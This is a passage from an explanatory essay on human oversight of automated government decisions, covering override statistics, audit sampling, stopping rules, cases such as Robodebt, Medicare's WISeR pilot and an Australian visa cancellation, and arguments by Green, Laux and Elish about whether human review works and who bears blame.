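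Suppose the hypothetical agency's reviewers override half of the 800 wrong proposed suspensions and 2% of the 9,200 correct ones. They override 400 wrong proposals and 184 correct ones, a total of 584, or 5.84% of the 10,000 proposals. The table compares them with three other groups of reviewers who also override 584 proposals.

| Which proposals the reviewers override | Wrong proposals they fix | Correct proposals they spoil | Wrong results afterwards |
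| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only wrong ones | 584 | 0 | 216 |
| Half of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones | 400 | 184 | 584 |
| A random selection | 47 | 537 | 1,290 |
| Only correct ones | 0 | 584 | 1,384 |

Without reviewers, there would be 800 wrong results. The first two groups reduce that number and the last two increase it, but a manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell which groups are helping. Setting a target for the rate would not help either, because reviewers could meet it by overriding cases at random.

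A low override rate limits how many mistakes reviewers can have fixed by overriding, since each override corrects at most one. If an independent check found that 8% of a program's results were wrong, and officials had changed only 0.58%, they would have missed at least 93% of the mistakes, even if every change was right. This calculation isn't possible for Poland's profiles because nobody has a reliable error rate for them.

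An official may also override the computer without thinking it made a mistake. In Allegheny, a worker might agree that a family is at high risk but still screen out the call because a colleague has just investigated the family.

### What an agency needs to record

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study Allegheny's overrides because the county had kept the score that staff saw, could recalculate the score they should have seen, and knew what happened to the families later. Many agencies keep only the final decision. To find out whether its officials are correcting mistakes, an agency would need to record:

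- the result the computer displayed, the data behind it and the version of the program
- any data that an official corrected, with the result before and after
- the final decision, and whether a change helped or harmed the person
- the reasons for changes and for a sample of acceptances
- how long the official spent on the case and which records they opened
- later appeals, complaints and reinstatements, including their outcomes

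The second item would have revealed some of the cases in which Polish counsellors chose answers to influence a profile. The third matters because agencies notice some mistakes more than others. Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that an agency can easily count the money it saves and the violations it detects, but not the crises it prevents.

Avola's records have gaps of this kind. The city's assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights included a question about how often it made errors. The answer was that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues attribute the lack of detail to limited expertise or resources, and they did not find evidence of rights violations. But they point out that if the city handles complaints one at a time and never combines them, it may not notice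 a recurring mistake.

Complaints and appeals would still miss people who don't contest a wrong result. An agency therefore has to have experienced staff decide a random sample of both accepted results and overrides again, without seeing the computer's result or the first official's decision. In the example above, the agency's reviewers accept 9,416 proposals, of which 400 are wrong. Checking 300 of these at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, a seventh of the review team's monthly hours. It would find about 13 wrong suspensions, from which the agency could estimate a total of roughly 400, give or take about 200.

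Green (2022) proposes that an agency should have to show that empirical evidence supports its planned form of human oversight, and obtain democratic approval, before it adopts an algorithm. An agency could gather this evidence in a trial on old cases whose correct results it has already established, as long as officials get the same few minutes per case in the trial as they will afterwards.

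## How can a few officials supervise thousands of automated decisions?

The hypothetical agency's five reviewers can properly check 2,100 of its 10,000 monthly suspensions. If suspensions take effect automatically, the people in the other 7,900 cases depend on somebody supervising the system as a whole. Staff can test it before launch, audit a random sample of its results, set alerts for unusual patterns and look for common causes in complaints and appeals. When they find a serious fault, someone has to stop the system and correct every affected case, but the staff who find the fault often lack the power to do either.

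### Testing before launch

The simplest test is to run the system on old cases with known answers, but even a perfect score doesn't prove that it makes no mistakes. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting 300 randomly chosen cases all right. At 10,000 decisions a month, that system would get about 100 people's cases wrong each month.

An agency can also run the new system alongside its existing process for a few months and compare the results before any of them takes effect. This can expose faults that tests on old cases miss, such as a database query that fails on live data. But a trial only tests the procedure staff follow during it. HMRC's staff checked payroll records first in its 2024 pilot but not in the 2025 rollout, so the pilot was a poor guide to how the rollout would go.

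The senior official who approves the launch can postpone it, but a minister may already have announced the start date, and the budget may already count the savings. The recent US launch of WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) left little room for testing. WISeR is a pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65. Private companies use AI to help review doctors' requests for advance approval of more than a dozen procedures. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek report, the pilot began in six states on 1 January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it was working with the companies to have their online portals in place by 5 January and to test them.

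By the end of March, CMS had sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials it questioned. In June, CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* described continuing problems. A trial with a few clinics could have shown whether the companies could keep up with the requests, though more testing might not have revealed the pattern of denials.

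### What a random audit can find

Once the system is running, auditors can take a random sample of its results and work out the right answer in each case from the original documents. Checking 200 of the hypothetical agency's 10,000 cases at 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, less than a tenth of the reviewers' monthly time.

Because 8% of the suspensions are wrong, the auditors should find about 16 errors. Another sample of 200 might contain 11 or 21. The usual formula for the 95% interval, with an error rate *p* and a sample of *n* cases, is:

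*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 200, this gives 8% plus or minus 3.8 percentage points, or roughly 4% to 12%. The agency would know that it was wrongly suspending between 400 and 1,200 people a month. To halve that range, it would have to audit four times as many cases.

The audit is much weaker for small groups. If 2% of the cases, or 200 people, involve seasonal workers and half of their suspensions are wrong, the sample would contain only about four seasonal workers, with about two errors among them. There is a 13% chance that it would contain none of these errors. Even if the auditors looked at the group separately and found two errors in four cases, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

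Sampling by group solves this problem without extra work. The auditors decide in advance how many seasonal workers to check, then choose them at random from that group.

| How auditors choose the 200 cases | Seasonal workers in the sample | 95% interval for seasonal workers | 95% interval for all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random from everyone | About 4 | 7% to 93% | 4% to 12% |
| 50 seasonal workers and 150 others | 50 | 36% to 64% | 4% to 12% |
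| 100 seasonal workers and 100 others | 100 | 40% to 60% | 3% to 13% |

Checking 50 seasonal workers is enough to reveal a serious problem and barely affects the estimate for everyone else. However, the auditors must then weight the results by the size of each group. They would find about 36 errors in the 200 cases, and without weighting they would report an error rate of 18% instead of 8%.

The method only works if the agency thinks of the group and can identify its members. Seasonal work may not appear in the records, and the agency notices some groups only when several people complain about the same thing. An audit of suspensions can't find people whom the system underpaid but didn't suspend, so auditors need a separate sample of cases that weren't suspended.

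The head of internal audit can usually choose the sample and report the results, but can't make the program's managers act on them. The most likely cause of delay is a manager sending the auditors back to clear the queue, since nobody complains when an audit is late. Managers may also dispute the errors one by one. To limit these problems, the agency can define what counts as an error before the audit begins and have the auditors report to someone outside the program.

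### Alerts for unusual patterns

A monthly audit can miss a fault that starts the day after it. Automatic alerts are faster because they cover every case. The agency might set one for a sudden rise in suspensions, an office with far more suspensions than the others, or an income field that suddenly contains many zeros. An alert for zeros might have revealed Allegheny County's failed database queries long before researchers analysed them. HMRC might have noticed that its search covered five years of travel instead of one if it had compared the number of matches with the number it expected.

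Alerts mostly detect change, so if a rule has been wrong since the first day, its results will look normal. Robodebt's income averaging could have run for years without triggering an alert, because the method stayed the same.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If an agency tracks 50 measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, it can expect about ten false alarms in a month of 20 working days. An analyst who has investigated nine false alarms may not look closely at the next alert. The analyst also rarely has the power to stop the system. A warning may have to pass through a manager, a technology department and an outside supplier while the system continues to suspend people.

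### A complaint about a cancelled visa

People who complain or appeal know facts that the system lacks. One well-founded complaint can reveal a fault that affects thousands of other people, but only if the person handling it accepts that the system could be wrong.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes how such supervision failed in an Australian immigration case. Mr D, as the Ombudsman calls him, had applied for a protection visa for himself and his family. The Department of Home Affairs refused, and Mr D appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. One division of the tribunal set aside the refusal and sent his application back to the department. Three months later, a second division dealt with his wife's case and noted that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the first had already decided it.

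The department recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction, but not why. A bridging visa lets someone stay while awaiting a decision. Under the migration rules, it ends if the person's application for review was not made lawfully. The system treated the entry as meaning that Mr D's application had not been made lawfully, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled his bridging visa. His employer suspended him, and the family lost its only income.

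Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told him to apply again. When he did, it rejected the application as invalid, saying he had no protection visa application awaiting a decision, although the tribunal had just sent one back. It rejected another application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. The department had the information it needed to revoke it but did not check that information.

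Mr D also complained several times. The department replied that a decision could not be reviewed once made, and that he should stop making new complaints about it. It granted a visa on his third application, after the family had gone more than two months without income.

Several officials dealt with Mr D, but they treated the cancellation as a fact about his case when it was what he was disputing. A complaint handler who compared the computer's result only with the department's record would have found that the two agreed. The mistake was visible only in the tribunal's decision, so auditors who rely on the same short database entry would miss it too.

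An agency could require complaint handlers to open the source document whenever someone disputes a fact, and give them the power to reverse the result. It could also have them record which rule or data field caused each mistake, so that it can spot recurring faults.

### Deciding when to stop the system

Recipients, lawyers, frontline staff and journalists warned about Robodebt, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017. The government did not stop relying solely on averaged income until 2019, after it conceded a court case. BTW Media argues that no publicly known process brought the complaints, review results and legal advice together and required a senior official to decide whether the scheme could continue. Each group could improve its own area, for example by making letters clearer, while the unlawful method stayed in use.

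BTW Media proposes agreeing in advance on thresholds at which the agency must suspend the rule at fault. Setting such a threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose a software update raises the hypothetical agency's error rate from 8% to 12%, adding 400 wrong suspensions a month. The agency audits 200 random cases each month and stops the system if the auditors find too many errors.

| Errors in 200 cases that stop the system | Chance of stopping in a normal month | Chance of stopping in a month with the fault |
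| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 or more | 18% | 84% |
| 24 or more | 3% | 53% |

With the higher threshold, the agency has only a slightly better than even chance of catching the fault in the first month. With the lower one, it will probably catch the fault but will also stop the system about twice a year when nothing is wrong. A week's pause would delay around 2,100 correct suspensions. As a compromise, the agency could carry out a larger audit within days if it finds 20 errors and stop the system immediately if it finds 24.

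Someone must still have the authority to apply the rule. A supervisor who can reverse individual suspensions may be unable to switch off the program. The executive who can switch it off may also be responsible for meeting its savings target. Ministers may resist a pause because it is a public admission that something is wrong. If the rule specifies who must act and by when, that official has less room to wait for another month of figures.

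Restarting a suspended system also needs a test. Australia's targeted compliance framework penalises unemployed people who do not meet requirements such as attending appointments. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October that some of the framework's most severe automated penalties would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to apply social security policy properly. The employment department said it was making "necessary IT changes" and improving guidance and training. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

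The department may well have fixed the problems, but a list of changes doesn't show that they work. It could have rerun the cases that led to the suspension and published how many came out differently. BTW Media recommends that a named executive sign any decision to resume, with independent checks of the law and the data.

### Finding everyone the fault affected

Stopping a system protects future claimants, but the agency also needs to search for the people already harmed, because most won't know that a fault exists. If three of the hypothetical agency's 16 audited errors arose because the program counted back pay as wages, that fault probably affected about 150 people that month. If the program has used that rule for nine months, the total may be around 1,350.

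To find wrongful suspensions, the agency needs a record of which rule and which data led to each suspension. If it deletes its logs after six months, it could not easily trace the first three months of an error that went unnoticed for nine months. With good records, it can rerun the old cases under the corrected rule and restore payments without making each person apply. The agency head or minister usually has to approve the cost, and lawyers may first have to settle whether the agency can reopen decisions that nobody challenged.

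The Ombudsman made six recommendations in Mr D's case, and the department accepted them all. They included apologies, better recording of tribunal outcomes and a review of why the correction took so long. They did not expressly include a search for other people whose visas the department might have cancelled in the same way.

Compensation can also depend on the person knowing to ask for it. The department told the Ombudsman that it had received no compensation claim from Mr D and that its website had information about the scheme. The Ombudsman thought an agency that knows its own error has caused hardship should tell the person about compensation directly. Large settlements can also take years to reach people. The Federal Court approved the A$475 million Robodebt settlement in June 2026, but by mid-July Services Australia had not yet reported finishing its assessment of the claims.

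### Automatic approvals and human refusals

An agency can also save staff time by letting the system grant benefits by itself but requiring a person to make every decision to refuse one. The system's unsupervised mistakes then cost the agency money instead of leaving an eligible person without help.

Suppose the agency uses this method for 10,000 new applications a month. The system grants 8,000 and sends the other 2,000, which it proposes to refuse, to the five reviewers. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes about 667 of the team's 700 monthly hours. If 10% of the proposed refusals are wrong, a careful team can stop up to 200 eligible people from being turned away each month.

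California has put the principle into law for private health cover. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid it by switching to fixed rules. It also covers delay, so an insurer could not have software leave a request unanswered instead of denying it.

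WISeR similarly bars AI alone from denying a claim and requires a human clinician to review every potential denial, according to the National Law Review. But the companies that employ the clinicians earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews. Hanson reports that the US Government Accountability Office found that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim. A company therefore has a financial reason to hire clinicians who agree with the AI, or to give clinicians little time to disagree.

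CMS has tried to offset that incentive. According to CMS, a company earns nothing for a denial that a patient or provider gets overturned through a claims appeal, and may have to repay money it has already received. This only works if people appeal. If one in ten wrongly denied patients wins an appeal and the rest give up, the company keeps its payment for the other nine. CMS's own audits are more promising, because auditors can check denials that nobody has challenged. The results count towards a quality score, and CMS can fine a company that makes inaccurate decisions or remove it from the program.

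Doctors can challenge a denial without a formal appeal. According to the consultancy Forvis Mazars (2025), they can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. In that discussion, the doctor could supply facts that the form left out. The companies are supposed to answer standard requests within three days and urgent ones within two. Doctors who reach an approval rate of 90% may also become exempt from advance approval, which leaves the companies' clinicians more time for other requests.

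The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) draws on about 1,000 pages of these records and reports widespread delays and denials and accounts of harm to patients. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) uses a second batch, which included CMS's warning letters, to argue for stricter legal limits on automated decisions. The EFF is campaigning for such limits, and records of complaints can't establish how often clinicians wrongly approved a denial. The letters are stronger evidence because CMS wrote them, but a questionable pattern of denials doesn't show whether the clinicians read the files.

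CMS could test whether the clinicians catch errors by adding requests it knows are valid to their queues, marked as proposed denials. If the clinicians approved almost none of these requests, the human review would be largely a formality.

#### What wrong approvals cost

If 2% of the hypothetical agency's 8,000 automatic grants each month are wrong, 160 ineligible people start receiving a benefit. At $1,000 a month each, the agency overpays that group $960,000 if it takes six months to notice. After dealing with the refusals, the reviewers have only 33 hours left, enough to audit about 100 of the 8,000 grants. They would expect to find two errors, but that result could occur whether about 20 of the 8,000 grants were wrong or more than 500. Dishonest applicants may also learn which answers lead to automatic approval, so the error rate could rise after launch.

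Wrongly approving a claim can also hurt the person who made it. Someone who applied honestly may later be told to repay six months of payments. In medicine, a wrong approval can lead to an unnecessary operation. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of WISeR's first six months. Compared with other states, the pilot states had about 15% fewer epidural steroid injections and about 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Use of services outside the program did not change significantly. Many of the procedures patients went without were probably of little value, but the study does not show how many patients needed them. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring doctors to get permission.

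An agency worried about overpayments may set the system to approve fewer applications. If the system then sends reviewers 4,000 applications instead of 2,000, they have 10.5 minutes for each one, and their refusals become less careful.

#### A queue that rejects nobody

Humanitarian aid raises a harder problem, because there is seldom enough money for everyone who qualifies. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model that would rank households for aid according to moral judgements collected from people in many cultures. Under its governing rule, the system may queue households for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Officials would set the weights, veto results and be able to see why the model ranked one household above another.

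Nowak has good reason to distrust automatic exclusion. Novissi, a programme in Togo, used mobile phone data to find the poorest households, and in a rural evaluation it missed 53% of those it meant to reach. The government's geographic options would have missed more, between 55% and 67%. A well-calibrated household survey score would have missed fewer, about 37%, but it needed a national register that Togo did not have.

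The rule against rejection does not protect low-ranked households. If 1,000 households qualify and the money runs out after 400, a family ranked 900th receives nothing, even though nobody has rejected it. The ranking determines the outcome unless officials look beyond the top of the list. They could review a random sample of lower-ranked households, or reserve part of the budget for households that an official moves up.

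AllotNet is still untested in practice. Nowak trained it on 5.6 million simulated sessions in which artificial people made allocation choices, and it recovered the preferences Nowak had given them. This is a sensible check, because real moral judgements have no known correct answers to compare against. But nobody has trained the model on real data, and the results don't show whether officials would notice a family it had ranked too low. Nowak also does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

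### Published rules and an outside auditor

All these arrangements depend on an agency being willing to look for its own mistakes. The Robodebt Royal Commission wanted outsiders to be able to look for them too. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) sets out the Commission's two recommendations on automation.

In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had followed neither Recommendation 17.1 nor Recommendation 17.2 in aged care. Recommendation 17.1 covers review, plain-language explanations and published rules, and also calls for the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Recommendation 17.2 calls for it to consider having a new or existing body audit the technical workings, fairness and ease of use of automated decisions.

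Published rules would have helped with Robodebt, since a welfare lawyer who saw the averaging method could have challenged it. They would not have helped Mr D, because the rule behind his cancellation was already public and the mistake was in his record. An auditor with access to individual cases might have found that mistake. Agencies can fairly object that publishing fraud checks would help people evade them, but they could still let independent experts examine the checks in confidence.

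The government accepted both recommendations, but the commission had asked it only to "consider" these reforms, so accepting them did not commit it to a law or a new auditor. In November 2024, both were officially listed as "Ongoing". The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation on the framework that ran from that month until January 2025. BTW Media reports that the government's March 2026 update still listed the framework and audit work as ongoing. In the Australian Government's July 2026 announcement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, ministers gave the task to the Attorney-General and promised to "develop a framework" but set no deadline.

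Kate Chaney's private member's bill would put both recommendations into law, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. As OPAX summarises it, agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, and a person would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them. The tracker lists no progress since Chaney introduced it on 7 September. An audit could expose a fault, but the Ombudsman normally recommends changes and can't order an agency to stop using a system. Home Affairs accepted every recommendation in Mr D's case, but the health department only "noted" the call for a human override in aged care.

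A narrower duty takes effect sooner, on 10 December 2026. Privacy policies must then explain how organisations use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this can include ordinary software and cases where a person makes the final decision. The duty also applies to federal agencies, but an agency could describe the kinds of information and decisions involved without publishing the rule that connects them. A reader might learn that a program compares tax data with reported income, but not that it averages the income across the year.

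## Should a human have the last word, and who answers for mistakes?

Audits and published rules can make an automated system more accurate. Many people would still want a human to be able to overrule it, for reasons that have little to do with its error rate.

### What a person can add

Rules are general, so an agency will eventually meet someone the rule-makers did not foresee. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can give such a person "individual justice", which means assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them.

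Suppose a program suspends the benefits of anyone who misses two appointments at the job centre. A man misses two because the police have told him to stay out of the area after a neighbour threatened to kill him. Nobody put this on the list of accepted excuses. An official can see that the rule is for people who have stopped looking for work, and that the man isn't one of them.

Binns drew a related contrast earlier, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). In machine learning, "individual fairness" means treating similar people similarly. Despite the similar name, this contradicts individual justice, because deciding who is similar requires comparing cases. If the official excuses this man, someone whose record looks the same may have lost the benefit.

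The man needs an official who can make an exception, but he doesn't need one to approve every suspension. An official who spends four minutes on his attendance record doesn't know why he missed the appointments, so a right to explain himself before the payment stops would help him more than having the official approve the suspension. Requiring prior approval is easier to justify for people who can't speak up in time, such as those with dementia and no relatives nearby. Neither arrangement helps if the official has no power to depart from the rule, as in Australian aged care.

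In a broader argument about decisions that need a moral or value judgment, Solove and Matsumi (2024) say that automated decisions often rely too much on what an agency can count, which changes the nature of the decision. They also say that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. If both points are right, officials should make such decisions themselves, preferably before they see a computer's answer. For example, an official would judge how well a parent cares for a child instead of approving a score for that care.

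People also want someone to listen to them. *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of human oversight in EU policy, describes how the law relies on a human decision-maker for proportionality, common sense and the encounter that lets people feel heard. An official working through a queue of proposals doesn't talk with the claimant, who may not even know that the official exists. A phone call or a hearing gives the claimant a chance to speak. That is a reason to hold hearings, and to hold them before a payment is cut if the person has nothing else to live on.

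Whether people think a decision is fair is a poor test of whether a human properly reviewed it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm was less fair than a human judge. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely scrutinised it. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. An agency could apparently satisfy most people with a reviewer who simply approves the algorithm's recommendations.

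The remaining argument is that a person can give reasons and answer questions about them. Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach have a 2026 paper, listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, on how giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. But an official who approved a score without reading the file can only repeat the score. Claimants would learn more from whoever chose the rule or from a reviewer who had examined their case, and an agency can make both available without requiring an official to sign every result.

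Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, writes that European law has embraced a right to a human decision and American law is moving the same way, but no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. It could be met by a person who only signs the decision or by one who gives the case full attention, which would help a claimant far more.

### What a human veto costs

Officials are inconsistent, which was the Australian health department's reason for removing the override in aged care. They can also be biased: American studies have found that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Inconsistency and bias are good reasons to make officials record each override and to compare the records by office and by group. They are weaker reasons to abolish overrides, because a program without them repeats its own mistakes in every similar case.

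Overrides may also go to the people who argue best. Binns warns that applying human judgment unevenly can itself create inequities in individual justice. Suppose that half of the hypothetical agency's 800 wrongly suspended claimants have an adviser and half don't. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second appeal successfully, the appeals correct 400 mistakes. Of the 400 people still wrongly suspended, 300 have no adviser.

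This is a stronger objection to relying on appeals alone than to checking every case, because a reviewer who opens every file also sees the cases of people who never complain. An agency that relies on appeals can reduce the unfairness by paying for independent advice and by correcting every similar case when one appeal exposes a faulty rule.

Reviewing only appeals would give the agency's reviewers more time for each case. Suppose its five reviewers see only the cases of people who object, again assuming that 60% of wrongly targeted people and 10% of the others do so. They would then have 1,400 cases and 30 minutes for each, compared with 4.2 minutes if they had to approve every case. Thirty minutes is enough time to read the file and phone the claimant.

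That saving is fair only if the agency keeps paying people while they appeal. Some harms, such as wrongly taking a child from home, are so hard to undo that a person should decide every case before the agency acts, whatever the staff cost.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

A final say is worth little if the person who has it can't tell when the computer is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments have assumed this ability without checking for it. He examined 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. They took three approaches:

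- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Twelve of these let people ask for human intervention after the decision.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. They include Canada's directive and all ten documents about the risk scores.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. In these, the overseer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other relevant information.

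Green first argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, and a right to human intervention afterwards helps only those who ask for it. Giving officials discretion to override the system fails because people are bad at judging when to do so. He cites London police officers who judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

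The "meaningful" policies do not define the word, and Green thinks their components are ineffective or very hard to achieve. Explanations and training, for example, do not reliably stop people from trusting wrong advice. Scores may also change how people weigh a decision, even when they don't simply defer to the score. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, participants who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it. Agencies also often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

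His second claim is that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it, but the promise of human review lets the agency keep using it unchanged. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise. When critics pointed out its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion".

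Green's main legal example is State v. Loomis (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the score's possible errors and biases. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, since a score that may not change any sentence has no use. That is a little unfair to the court, because a score can make no difference in one case and a large difference in another. But he is right that the ruling gave judges little help in using a score that might be biased, since they had no way to tell how far it had already influenced them.

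Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight", in two stages. First, the agency must justify the system in writing. It must show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the agency can mostly leave it to the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should use the algorithm only as far as research shows it helps them.

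The agency must also show that people and the algorithm work well together. Green suggests testing this with members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will use the algorithm. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring how well the officials and the algorithm work together after launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology. For American state and federal agencies, he would adapt the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

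### Can better conditions rescue human oversight?

People can sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green himself mentions that Allegheny County's call screeners caught many wrong scores, and much of the evidence against human oversight comes from forecasting tasks in which the overseers had no records to check. His proposal makes sense even if oversight fails only in some offices, because each agency should then have to show whether its own oversight works.

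Green also treats overrides mainly as quality control. The man with the threatening neighbour would need an override even if the program were extremely accurate, because no agency can rewrite a program in advance for a situation that may arise only once.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on the new system, which protects people from another Robodebt but can also keep a bad existing system in place. If officials get 12% of 10,000 monthly decisions wrong and a program would get 8% wrong, an unnecessary year's delay in approval would give 4,800 more people wrong decisions. A small trial whose results can be quickly reversed would lose less time. Even with democratic approval, claimants would need rights that a council can't vote away, because voters who never expect to claim a benefit may approve a harsh system for those who do.

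Johann Laux accepts much of Green's argument but focuses on how to organise the overseers. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux would design human oversight the same way, assuming that any overseer may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust".

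Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, whose judgment can change the initial result, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it later. A caseworker who approves a suspension before it takes effect is in the first group, and an auditor or appeal reviewer is in the second. He proposes six principles:

- Justification: the agency gives evidence that the overseers can do their job.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
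- Collective decisions: several people decide together.
- Limited competence of institutions: no single overseer gets too much power, and overseers check one another.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can challenge failed oversight through complaints, appeals or courts.
- Transparency: the public can see how oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux's principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but may remove them just as they have learned how the system works. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence. He also warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty, because people agree less easily on what counts as a fair decision than on what counts as an injury.

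When several people review each case, the results depend on how their votes are combined. In the earlier example, a single reviewer per case, who rejects half of the wrong suspensions and 5% of the correct ones, fixes 400 mistakes and makes 460 new ones. If three such reviewers check each case independently and the majority decides, they still fix 400 mistakes but make only about 67 new ones. If any one of the three can stop a suspension, they fix 700 and make about 1,310. Three reviewers also cost three times as much, and their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if they all look at the same misleading screen.

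Chiodo and colleagues would change when the person takes part. They want the law to require more than a chance to accept or stop the output, and ideally to require repeated exchanges between the person and the system. For example, a program might ask a caseworker whether a deposit was wages before it calculated anything. This partly answers Green's point about the mismatch, because the caseworker supplies a fact the program lacks and doesn't have to check its output afterwards. After many exchanges, however, it may be impossible to tell whose contribution caused a mistake.

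### How blame reaches the person with the least control

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged at the start of the accident.

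Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the accident to explain how someone with little control can be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that attention did not extend beyond them to the people who had designed the control room or cut corners on maintenance.

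Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had allegedly been watching a phone, but not the company, although investigators had found a poor safety culture there. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, repeatedly misclassified her, and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact.

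Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, cites research that drivers need about ten seconds to regain basic control of an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds to drive it adequately. He argues that the driver is there mainly to reassure the public and to be held liable. He calls this "quasi-automation", the term the EDPS borrowed from him. Another of his examples is a border officer who receives a list of suspicious passengers from an algorithm. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveller, so they have little time to question the list.

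Wagner argues that most laws regulate either human or machine decisions, so a machine's decision that an official rubber-stamps escapes the safeguards for automated ones. The official then looks responsible for a judgment that nobody made. The EU Court's SCHUFA ruling has since made those safeguards harder to avoid under the GDPR, but it does not settle which person should answer for a mistake.

Agencies and vendors also benefit when people are reassured that a human is involved. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for describing a system in the most flattering way, as having a "human in the loop", without disclosing what the human can't do. The law can encourage this. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did. Wilson and colleagues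 recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it, but Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that most people won't.

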